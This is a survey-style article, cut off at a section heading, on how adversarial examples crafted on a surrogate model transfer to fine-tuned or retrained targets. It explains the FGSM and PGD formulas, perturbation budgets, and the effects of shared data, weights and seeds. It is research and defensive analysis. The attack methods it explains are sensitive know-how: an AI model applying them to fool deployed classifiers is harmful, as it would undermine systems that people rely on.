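# Shared training data, shared pretrained weights and the transfer of adversarial examples to fine-tuned models

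## What does it mean for an attack to transfer, and what can two models share?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker takes a photograph that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels correctly and adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives it a different label. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that other networks misclassified some of the images altered to fool the first, even when those networks had different layer sizes or were trained on a disjoint set of images.

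An attack transfers when an input made to fool one model also fools another. This matters for security because an attacker who cannot look inside a system can prepare the attack on a different one. The surrogate model is the one the attacker holds and computes the attack on, and the target model is the one the attacker wants to fool. The surrogate is also called the source, proxy or teacher, and the target is also called the victim or student.

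The two models may have little or a great deal in common. Many developers now build private models by fine-tuning, which means taking a base model with published weights and training it further on their own task. An attacker can download the same base model.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) gives the usual formal definition. For a classifier f and an input x that f classifies correctly, a changed input x′ = x + δ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Most image researchers measure δ by its max norm, the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 levels. An adversarial example made on the surrogate transfers if the target's label changes too. Katzir and Elovici call the transfer targeted when both models give the same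 wrong label, and non-targeted when any wrong label counts.

### Computing the attack

Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is bad. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The attacker chooses the adjustment using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.

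The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient. The attack moves every pixel by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, this single step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

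Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. The search starts from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 under a budget of 8. Seven such steps could carry a pixel 14 levels, so the projection does real work. PGD follows bends in the surrogate's loss that a single step misses. Whether the target's loss bends in the same places is another matter.

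### From a shared task to shared weights

A surrogate and its target share at least a task. For example, both may sort photographs into the same categories, even if their developers collected different photographs in different ways. A closer pair also shares a data distribution, with examples drawn from the same kind of source but none in common. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) built such a pair, using 5,900 images of handwritten eights and nines for the target and 5,900 different ones for the surrogate.

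Two models are more closely related still if they share some or all of their training examples. The fraction they share is called the data overlap. There is reason to expect overlap to affect transfer beyond the effect of a shared distribution. A classifier's decision boundaries are the surfaces in input space where its answer switches from one label to another, and Katzir and Elovici argue that their location depends on the data, the algorithm and chance. Training examples fix the boundaries locally. Where examples are sparse, training barely changes the network's random initial weights, so the boundary stays where the initialization placed it.

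Two models can also have the same architecture, training data and training procedure but different random seeds. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two models share more if they also have pretrained weights in common, either because one is the base of the other or because both were trained from the same base. They share the most when all their weights are identical, which means the surrogate and the target are the same model.

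This ladder is not strictly nested, because models can share weights without sharing data, or the reverse. Two networks that differ only in their seed share every training example but, if both started from scratch, no weights. A base model and a private model fine-tuned from it start from the same weights but may share neither a task nor any fine-tuning examples. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary one kind of sharing while holding the other fixed. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which proposes a defence for fine-tuned speech recognisers, compares several rungs in one setting: the published base model, a surrogate trained on other speech (read audiobooks, where the target's recordings were crowdsourced from volunteers), a surrogate trained on the target's own data with only the seed changed, and the target itself.

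How much of the base model remains in the private model depends on how the developer adapts it. A model can be split into a backbone, or encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a head, the final layer or layers, which turns those features into an answer.

In linear probing, the developer trains only a new final layer for the new task and leaves the published backbone unchanged. Anyone who downloads the base model therefore has all of the private model except that layer.

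Full fine-tuning starts from the published weights and updates all of them on the new task. How far the backbone drifts from the original depends on how long and how hard the developer trains it.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning keeps most of the weights frozen and trains a small set of added or selected ones. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, the developer trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The backbone's features can still change, unlike in linear probing, because the added product alters what each adapted layer computes.

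### What the attacker knows

Demontis and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the input representation (pixels, for images), the learning algorithm and the final weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. Their black-box attacker knows only the representation and collects similar data to train a surrogate model.

Papers use "black-box" in different senses, which can make two results look more comparable than they are. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can observe only the target's outputs, while the black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues may not query the target at all. The difference is large in practice, since repeated queries let an attacker correct the attack as it goes. An attack prepared without sending the target any inputs is a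 zero-query attack.

Open weights give attackers an intermediate level of access, called grey-box access, in which they know part of how the target was made. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) describe this access for models that read brain signals from scalp electrodes. They write the private model as F = A(f₀, D), where f₀ is the public encoder, A the adaptation procedure and D the private data. Their attacker has only the weights of f₀ and a small set of labelled recordings for the same task, none of them from D. The attacker cannot see the private model's weights, outputs or gradients, and cannot query it. They assume that fine-tuned models inherit some of their base model's weaknesses, and test this attacker against private models made by linear probing and by full fine-tuning.

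### A first-order account of transfer

For small perturbations, a few lines of algebra mostly explain why a perturbation computed on one model can affect another. The derivation here follows Demontis and colleagues.

Write g for the surrogate's gradient at the input x and h for the target's gradient at the same input. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by approximately the inner product δ · h, that is, the sum over all pixels of the change to the pixel times the target's slope there. The attacker does not know h. What the attacker can do is maximise δ · g, with no entry of δ larger than ε. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, so the best choice is to push each one by ε in the direction of its own slope. That gives δ = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM. The rise in the target's loss is then

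ε · sign(g) · h

An attacker with white-box access would have used sign(h) instead and gained ε times the L1 norm of h, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. No perturbation within the budget can gain more, as long as the linear approximation holds.

In an invented example with three pixels and ε = 0.1, the surrogate's gradient is (3, −1, 2), so the attacker's step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). If an unrelated target has gradient (2, 1, 1), the step raises its loss by 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, out of a possible 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. The increase is smaller than it could be because the two gradients have opposite signs at the second pixel, so the attacker's change to that pixel lowers the target's loss. If a target fine-tuned from the surrogate has gradient (2.5, −0.5, 2.2), the same step raises its loss by 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.52, which is the maximum possible, 0.1 × (2.5 + 0.5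 + 2.2). Fine-tuning changed every number in the gradient but none of the signs, so the surrogate's step is still the best one against this target.

So under a max-norm budget, the attacker's share of the white-box gain depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with the most weight on pixels where the target's gradient is largest in magnitude. Demontis and colleagues show that if the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, the share is exactly the cosine of the angle between g and h, the usual measure of gradient alignment. This cosine can differ from the share under a max-norm budget. In the example, the unrelated target has a cosine of about 0.76 with the surrogate, but the attacker gets only half of the possible gain.

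The formula also explains why transfer rates change when surrogate and target swap roles, since sign(g) · h and sign(h) · g are different quantities. Katzir and Elovici note that this asymmetry is hard to reconcile with the idea that transfer simply measures how similar two models are. If the attacker holds the model with gradient (2, 1, 1) and attacks the one with (3, −1, 2), the gain is 0.4 out of a possible 0.6, or two thirds, compared with a half in the other direction.

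The linear explanation of adversarial examples is a local one and works best at small perturbation budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues held that networks behave almost linearly near an input, so a perturbation can fool a model if it has a positive inner product with the model's gradient and ε is large enough. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and reports evidence against it. An image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and there is significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grows, successful perturbations align less with the gradient at the original image, and some even point against it. Within these limits, the linear explanation still has some predictive value. For images of eights and nines, Demontis and colleagues found that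 the better the gradients of surrogate and target aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box attack, though their models were small by present standards.

A perturbation can raise the target model's loss without causing a mistake. The model makes a mistake only if the perturbation moves the input across one of the model's decision boundaries, and some inputs are much closer to a boundary than others. This is one reason researchers count mistakes over many inputs.

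### Scoring a transfer attack

The most common score is the transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. It depends on whether one counts every input the attacker tried or only the examples that fooled the surrogate. It also depends on whether the target is considered fooled whenever its answer differs from the true label, or only when the perturbation changed its answer. If the target already misclassifies a tenth of clean inputs, counting every wrong label credits the attack with most of those errors, even though it didn't cause them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoid this problem by testing only on inputs that all the models under comparison classify correctly before the attack.

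Other researchers report the target's accuracy under attack and compare it with its clean accuracy. Cong and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that a common class cannot dominate the result.

Neither score distinguishes an attack that transfers well from a target that is easy to attack. In the invented example, the fine-tuned target has the larger gradient as well as the better aligned one, so even a white-box attacker would gain more on it. The remedy is to divide by what a white-box attack achieves on the same target, which Wang and colleagues call normalised transfer success. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%. A 7-step white-box PGD attack cut that by 37.3 points, while the same attack computed on a copy of the network trained only on ordinary images cut it by 1.3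 points. The white-box result shows that the target could be broken, so the second drop was small because of the surrogate, which had the same architecture but was trained differently. White-box success is a strict upper limit only under the linear approximation, though. Demontis and colleagues point out that a search on a smooth surrogate sometimes finds a better perturbation than a search on the target's own jagged loss.

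A fair test also needs a comparison with random noise of equal size. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that zero-mean noise has, on average, an inner product of zero with any gradient. Any damage it does therefore comes from the size of the change, not its direction. In high dimensions, random noise rarely aligns closely with the gradient. On a 784-pixel digit, if the target's slope is equally steep at every pixel, random signs typically reach about 1/28 of the maximum gain.

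Szegedy and colleagues ran this control from the start. A heavily constrained linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial examples made on a small network, but this isn't evidence of transfer, because it misclassified 21.2% of the same images when they were unchanged and 18.3% when they had random noise larger than the adversarial changes. The same adversarial examples did transfer to a second, wider network, which misclassified only 6.6% of them but made no mistakes on the clean or noisy images.

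Large budgets make such confusions worse. Many transfer studies let the attack change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255 and count any wrong label as a success. Wang and colleagues argue that a perturbation this large can spoil the image's content for many models at once, whether or not those models share a weakness. Their main test allows only 4 levels. They also run a harder test that allows 16 levels but requires the target model to give a particular wrong label chosen in advance, which general damage to the image seldom produces.

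The most important control for claims about shared weights is an unrelated surrogate. Suppose attacks computed on the base model fool the fine-tuned model 60% of the time, and attacks computed on a model that someone else trained from scratch for the same task fool it 55% of the time. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence that shared weights helped. The unrelated surrogate also has to match the base model closely in architecture, accuracy and training. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates (ones whose training penalises complexity) produced attacks that transferred better on average across a range of targets. If the base model is smoother than the unrelated surrogate, its attacks could therefore transfer better even if the shared weights contributed nothing.

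## How much does transfer depend on sharing training examples?

Two models' training data can have the same examples, the same distribution or the same set of labels. Two hospitals that train classifiers on their own chest X-rays have no examples in common. If their machines and patients are alike, the X-rays come from roughly the same distribution, but the label sets match only if both hospitals sort X-rays into the same diagnoses. An attacker can often guess a private model's labels and collect similar images, but can seldom get the images the developer used, so keeping the data private would be a good defence if transfer depended on having those images.

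### Networks trained on separate images

Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images in half and trained three small networks. Networks 1 and 2 had different layer sizes and were trained on the first half. Network 3 had the same layer sizes as network 1 but was trained on the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of clean test images.

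For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would fool one network, then showed the changed image to the other two. These changes had an average root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then repeated the test with the changes enlarged to 0.1.

| Surrogate and target | Training images | Layer sizes | Target's error, smallest change | Target's error, enlarged change |
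|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | same half | different | 26.2% | 98% |
| 2 against 1 | same half | different | 6.25% | 96% |
| 1 against 3 | separate halves | same | 5.9% | 43% |
| 3 against 1 | separate halves | same | 8.2% | 27% |
| 2 against 3 | separate halves | different | 5.1% | 22% |
| 3 against 2 | separate halves | different | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | – | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

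When the adversarial changes were enlarged, sharing training images greatly increased transfer. A target trained on the same half of the images as the surrogate misclassified at least 96% of the adversarial examples, even though its layers had different sizes. When the two models were trained on separate halves, the target misclassified between 22% and 50%, still at least eight times the error from random noise of the same size.

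The pattern mostly disappears with the smallest changes. Network 1 misclassified 8.2% of the examples made on network 3, which was trained on none of network 1's images, but only 6.25% of those made on network 2, which was trained on all of them. This is probably because a smallest-change attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so it fools another network only if that network's boundary is no further out. An attacker who wanted the attack to transfer would make a larger change, so the results for enlarged changes are the better guide. However, each figure comes from a single pair of networks, and no two networks differed only in their random seed.

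Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, took five smaller, disjoint subsets of 10,000 images each from the same collection. They trained five kinds of model on each subset: deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They then attacked each of the 25 models with 10,000 altered test images, using a budget of 0.3 for FGSM attacks. More than 94% of the adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between deep networks. Transfer rates were lower within each of the other three kinds of model.

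Those figures show how well an attack can do with no shared examples, but not what sharing would have added, because no two models of the same kind learned from the same subset. A second experiment by Papernot and colleagues allows a comparison. They trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images, so every pair shared all its examples. The deep network misclassified at most 38.27% of the adversarial examples from any one model, which is less than the lowest rate between deep networks trained on separate data. Attacks on the deep network therefore seem to have been helped more by using a surrogate of the same kind than by using one trained on the same data. The comparison is loose because the second experiment used a smaller budget, 0.25, and five times as many training images.

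### Why separate samples can produce the same weak points

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes one explanation of these results, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They argue that adversarial vulnerability is a property of the dataset. In their account, images contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well enough to be useful in training but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Models trained on the same kind of images tend to learn the same non-robust features, so an attack that reverses them on one model should work on others too.

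Goodfellow and colleagues give a different explanation, based on their claim that networks are nearly linear. In a linear classifier, the weight on each pixel summarises many examples. Two large samples from the same source therefore give similar weights, and the weights determine the gradient. The high transfer rate between logistic regression models fits this explanation well, since logistic regression draws linear boundaries.

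Under both explanations, attacks should transfer between models with separate training examples, and they did. But if the weakness belongs to the distribution, the particular sample a developer draws should matter little, and in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment it mattered a lot. A sample of 30,000 digits may be too small to reveal the distribution's common patterns. The experiment also compared only full overlap with none, so it can't show how the effect grows with partial overlap.

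### Varying the overlap in steps

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied the overlap directly. They considered an attacker who can't query the target, doesn't know its training data or full list of labels, and gets only one attempt. One of their examples is a hospital model that estimates pain from patients' faces, which someone seeking drugs might want to fool.

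The researchers gave each network half of the original training set, to keep the amount of training data constant. The proportion of images shared by the surrogate and the target ranged from 0% to 100%. Each network also learned only half of the classes, for example 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs, so the researchers could vary the overlap in classes too. Five levels of shared data and five of shared classes made 25 settings. For each setting they trained a new surrogate and a new target from scratch, and they repeated the whole experiment five times. The two networks had the same architecture but shared no weights.

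The percentage of shared data refers only to images of the shared classes. If two networks share 10 of their 50 classes and train on the same images of those classes, Richards and colleagues count this as 100% shared data, though the networks share only a fifth of their training examples.

The attack was PGD with a budget of 0.3 and 1,000 steps of size 0.01. The researchers measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, in percentage points, on test images from the shared classes. The table shows how this drop correlates with each kind of overlap. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

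| Dataset | Network | Training epochs | Correlation of success with shared data | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 20 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-50 | 200 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 200 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Judging by the squared correlations, shared data is associated with about two thirds of the variation in success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and shared classes with less than a tenth. On Fashion-MNIST, the shares are roughly reversed. However, a correlation does not measure the size of an effect. A coefficient of 0.81 means that success rose fairly steadily with overlap, but it could be the same whether the total rise was three points or thirty.

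The negative figure for CIFAR-10 is the hardest to accept, because it means attacks tended to do worse when the two networks had more training images in common. Richards and colleagues say they have no robust theory for why the sign changes. They suspect that adversarial effects are mixing with the separate problem of giving a network inputs unlike its training data.

The datasets also differed in length of training, which was 200 epochs (passes through the training set) for the two with a strong positive correlation for shared data, and 10 and 20 for the other two. CIFAR-100 also has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has fewer images. A network trained on each image 200 times, with few others of its class, may fit the individual images more closely, and sharing those images might then matter more. This is a guess, and Richards and colleagues did not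 test it by varying the length of training on one dataset.

The perturbation budget of 0.3 is another reason for caution. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the attack can change each pixel by up to about 76 of 255 levels. That is nearly five times the 16 levels that Wang and colleagues consider enough to spoil an image for many models at once. Richards and colleagues did not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the fall in accuracy came from the attack's direction and how much from the size of the change alone. Damage from size alone would explain why the attack succeeded at every level of overlap, but not why success rose with overlap on some datasets.

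They also tried the experiment on ImageNet itself, but cost limited them to one run each with 2, 50 and 100 shared classes, at most a tenth of ImageNet's classes. They present the results as incomplete. On the other datasets, results varied most between repeated runs when few classes were shared, so single runs at such small overlaps can't add much evidence.

### When the classes don't match

With fewer classes in common, success varied more from run to run on both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. Some of this variation probably comes from the test itself, because the researchers chose the shared classes at random and scored the attack only on images of those classes. When there were few shared classes, the result could depend heavily on which ones were drawn. The variation is still a problem for an attacker with a single attempt, who, as Richards and colleagues point out, has to plan for a bad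 draw rather than the average one.

An attack can also transfer poorly when the attacker doesn't know the target's label set. PGD changes the image in whichever direction raises the surrogate's loss fastest, and for a photograph of one breed of dog, that may be towards a similar breed. If the target has no class for the second breed, the change may have little effect on its prediction.

Richards and colleagues designed masked PGD to prevent this. Before computing a step, the attack multiplies the surrogate's class scores by a random mask, which removes some classes from the computation. It does this with 100 different masks and averages the resulting perturbations. This keeps any single class from dominating the attack, so the attack should depend less on which classes the target has. Each step takes 100 times as many gradient computations as in ordinary PGD, so the researchers cut the number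 of steps to 250.

With masking, the number of shared classes made almost no difference to success on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, and success rose smoothly with the amount of shared data. Shared data was also associated with higher success on these datasets under ordinary PGD. Richards and colleagues suggest that an attacker or defender run the masked attack with few shared classes and no shared data, and treat the result as a lower limit on the chance of success. This limit is empirical and has not been proven. They report no masked results for CIFAR-10, so we don't know whether masking would reverse the odd correlation there.

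Richards and colleagues then repeated the Mini-ImageNet experiment with a fast, FGSM-based version of adversarial training, in which a network learns from both clean and adversarial examples so that it resists attacks. Under attack, the adversarially trained targets were up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, and the gap widened as the networks shared fewer classes. The gap was almost uncorrelated with the amount of shared data (a correlation of 0.01). They suggest that adversarial training overfits to attacks that the defender could have generated from its own data and classes.

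Part of the harm seems to come from the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. The attack lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by fewer points, but their accuracy was lower to begin with. The researchers also adversarially trained both networks in each pair, so the attacker had a different surrogate from before, and the loss can't be attributed to the target's training alone.

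A shared set of labels helps the attacker, but an attack can work even when the label sets have nothing in common. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) first built a matrix showing which surrogate classes correspond to which target classes. To make the target give a chosen label, they pushed the image towards the surrogate's features for a closely related class. These targeted attacks could transfer even when the two models were also trained on separate datasets. The two sets of classes overlapped in meaning to different degrees across the three test environments.

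### The same images in altered form

Developers often alter their training images to make a model more accurate or more robust, so two networks trained on the same dataset can learn from different inputs. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker gains by copying the target's alterations. All their CIFAR-10 networks started from the same photographs, so the experiment varied the training distribution but not the underlying examples. The surrogates were ResNet-18 networks and the targets were VGG16 networks.

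They tried several alterations. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, Mixup blends two images, and Cutout blanks out a square. Label smoothing changes only the labels, making them less certain. They also tested target models trained adversarially with a small and a larger perturbation budget. The table gives the transfer rates when any wrong answer counts as a success.

| Target's training | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate with the target's training |
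|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Cutout | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial, small budget | 51.3% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial, larger budget | 22.5% | 69.6% |

Training the surrogate the same way as the target made the attack much less successful for CutMix, Mixup and label smoothing. It made little difference for Cutout, and it helped the attack a great deal against adversarially trained targets. In Richards and colleagues' adversarial-training experiment, the surrogate was adversarially trained like the target, which may have offset some of the protection that the target gained.

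Copying Mixup lowered the transfer rate by 15 points, which is surprising because it also brought the gradients of the two networks closer together, raising their cosine similarity from 0.04 to 0.16. Zhang and colleagues explain transfer by a trade-off between gradient similarity and smoothness, meaning how slowly a network's gradient changes as the input changes. The gradient of a rough surrogate changes quickly, so its value at the original image is a poor guide to its value further away. Mixup and CutMix generally made CIFAR-10 networks rougher, which would explain why copying them reduced transfer. Label smoothing fits this explanation less well, because it tended to make networks smoother, yet copying it still cut the transfer rate by more than 25 points.

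As the perturbation budget grows, transfer correlates less with gradient similarity and more with smoothness. Against a ResNet-50 target, raising the budget from 4 levels to 16 lowered the correlation with gradient similarity from 0.91 to 0.76 and raised the correlation with smoothness from 0.54 to 0.75. If shared examples help mainly by aligning gradients, a budget as large as the one Richards and colleagues used would tend to hide some of the effect of sharing them.

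### Images from another source

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, came closer to an attacker's real situation by collecting the attacker's and defender's images separately. DUMB stands for the three things that may differ between the two: the source of the dataset, the model architecture and the balance between classes. The tasks were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers gathered one set of 10,000 images through Bing and another through Google. They fine-tuned three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG11) on each set at four levels of class balance, for a total of 72 networks. They then used every network to attack all the networks for the same task.

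Architecture affected transfer the most. Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if they were trained on images from different search engines, and were almost ineffective when the architectures differed. Class balance also mattered. When one class made up a fifth of the target's training images, it was easy to make the target mistake that class for the larger one, but very hard to make it do the opposite.

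Alecci and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed less often when the surrogate and target are trained on images from different sources, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They tested the effect of the source by comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the other direction. The sources differ in both cases, so the comparison shows only whether the direction matters. On the task of telling men from women, attacks on the Google-trained targets succeeded more often, but those targets were also less accurate on clean images. A fairer test would hold the architecture fixed and compare surrogates trained on the target's own source with surrogates trained on the other one. It would also have to exclude pairs in which the surrogate is the target itself, as in their fully matched case.

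It is also unclear how much the two sources overlapped. Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each set but describe no check for images that appeared in both, and both sources were search engines, which cover much of the same web. Some pairs they count as having different data may therefore have shared training images.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to models that detect manipulated faces and videos. Its four cases vary whether the attacker's dataset and architecture each match the defender's. Here too the whole dataset changes at once, so the design can't measure how much sharing a given fraction of examples affects transfer.

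A change of source can also change the images on which the attacker computes the perturbation, as distinct from the images used to train the surrogate. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) varied only the former, in attacks that add one fixed perturbation to every image given to CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the attacks succeeded 69.2% of the time when the attacker computed the perturbation on ImageNet photographs and 65.4% with photographs from MSCOCO, another collection. The choice of surrogate models had more influence. Computing the perturbation on images unlike the target's may therefore reduce the success rate only slightly, at least with this type of attack.

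Some of the large advantage that Alecci and colleagues credit to a shared architecture may come from shared pretrained weights. They describe their networks as fine-tuned, so two networks of the same architecture probably started from the same published weights, while two of different architectures could not have.

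## How well do attacks carry over when two models differ only in their random seed?

Training the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds produces two models with different weights. An attacker who has the developer's data and training code can therefore train a surrogate that differs from the target only because of the seed. Testing such a pair measures how well attacks transfer when the attacker knows everything but the target's weights. By contrast, an attacker who downloads a base model may know many of the target's weights and none of its data. Szegedy and colleagues did not compare any pair of networks that differed only in their seed.

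### What a seed controls

The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random choices in dropout and augmentation. Dropout switches off some of the network's units at each training step, and augmentation crops, flips or recolours the images. An experiment that changes the seed measures the combined effect of all these choices, as Picard (2021) points out in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists parallel computation on graphics processors as another source of randomness, so a developer who reuses a seed may still get a slightly different model.

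Two models with different weights can still behave the same way. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's outputs. Training can also reach different solutions that fit the data about equally well. Two models with high accuracy must agree on most ordinary inputs. If each classifies 95.3% of the test images correctly, both must be right on at least 90.6% of them. This minimum doesn't apply to adversarial examples, which an attacker has chosen because at least one model gets them wrong.

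### Where retrained networks draw their boundaries

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared how retrained networks classify the space between images. They took the plane through three random CIFAR-10 training images, where most points are blends of the three, and had two networks classify 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that both networks put in the same class, averaged over 500 planes. The table gives the scores for copies trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

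| Network | Reproducibility score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Small vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Wider networks agreed more from one run to the next. Agreement broke down in networks only just large enough to fit their training data, especially when a fifth of the training labels were wrong. The decision regions of those networks split into many small fragments, which differed between runs.

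These scores cover long distances between images, while an adversarial example stays close to one image. Two networks could agree on most of a plane and still place the nearest boundary at different distances from the original image. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) is more relevant to attacks. It found that different models' boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, and that two models share a significant fraction of the directions in which an attack works. An attack along a shared direction transfers only if it moves far enough to cross both boundaries.

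### One surrogate against a hundred copies

Katzir and Elovici trained one surrogate and 100 targets with the same architecture, algorithm and data, so only the initial weights differed. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of a set of test images and tried every example on every target. They ran the experiment with a small convolutional network on MNIST and with VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
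|---|---|---|
| Test images used | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mean transfer rate, any wrong label | 8% | 36% |
| Mean transfer rate, same wrong label as the surrogate | 2% | 23% |

These rates are low for an attacker who knows so much. They also varied widely from image to image. On MNIST, the transfer rate had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples but only 0.02, on average, among examples made from the same image. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) similarly reports that the length of the change needed to fool MNIST networks varied less across five seeds for one image than across images for one seed.

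The choice of attack probably explains much of the low average. Katzir and Elovici used HopSkipJump, which starts from an image of another class and moves along the surrogate's boundary towards the original. The resulting example lies just past that boundary, which limits transfer, as it did for Szegedy and colleagues' smallest changes. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested two other attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model, and the resulting examples hardly transferred. On CIFAR-10 they didn't transfer even to the surrogate's own checkpoint from epoch 80 of 100.

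Katzir and Elovici also tried their MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. The mean transfer rate was 74%, versus 8% for the retrained copies of the surrogate. The forests have much less in common with the surrogate than those copies do, so the most likely explanation is that forests are easier to fool with changes of this size.

### How the perturbation budget changes the result

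If small changes fail because they exploit peculiarities of one model, larger ones should transfer better. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with 100 steps of PGD, kept the examples that fooled it, and tested them on four copies trained from other seeds. For each example, they measured how far the copies' average output moved from its value on the original image, then divided this by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes involved.

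A result near 0 means the attack exploited a flaw in one model. Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug. A result near 1 means the other copies respond to the change as they would to a real change of class. At small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs. Above a certain budget, most successful examples changed features that all the copies used. The same shift occurred in adversarially trained networks, but only at larger budgets.

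Adversarial examples built specifically not to transfer are also easier to undo by altering the image again than ordinary PGD examples are. Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training to both kinds. Only 4.5% of the ordinary examples went back to their original label, compared with 85.7% of those built not to transfer.

Transfer seems to depend on the attack method as well as the budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested transfer between two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, that differed in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. With the budget fixed at 16 levels, the results suggested that the methods best at fooling the surrogate transferred least. An attack that fits the surrogate closely may exploit details that the other copy doesn't have.

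### Whether the copies make the same mistake

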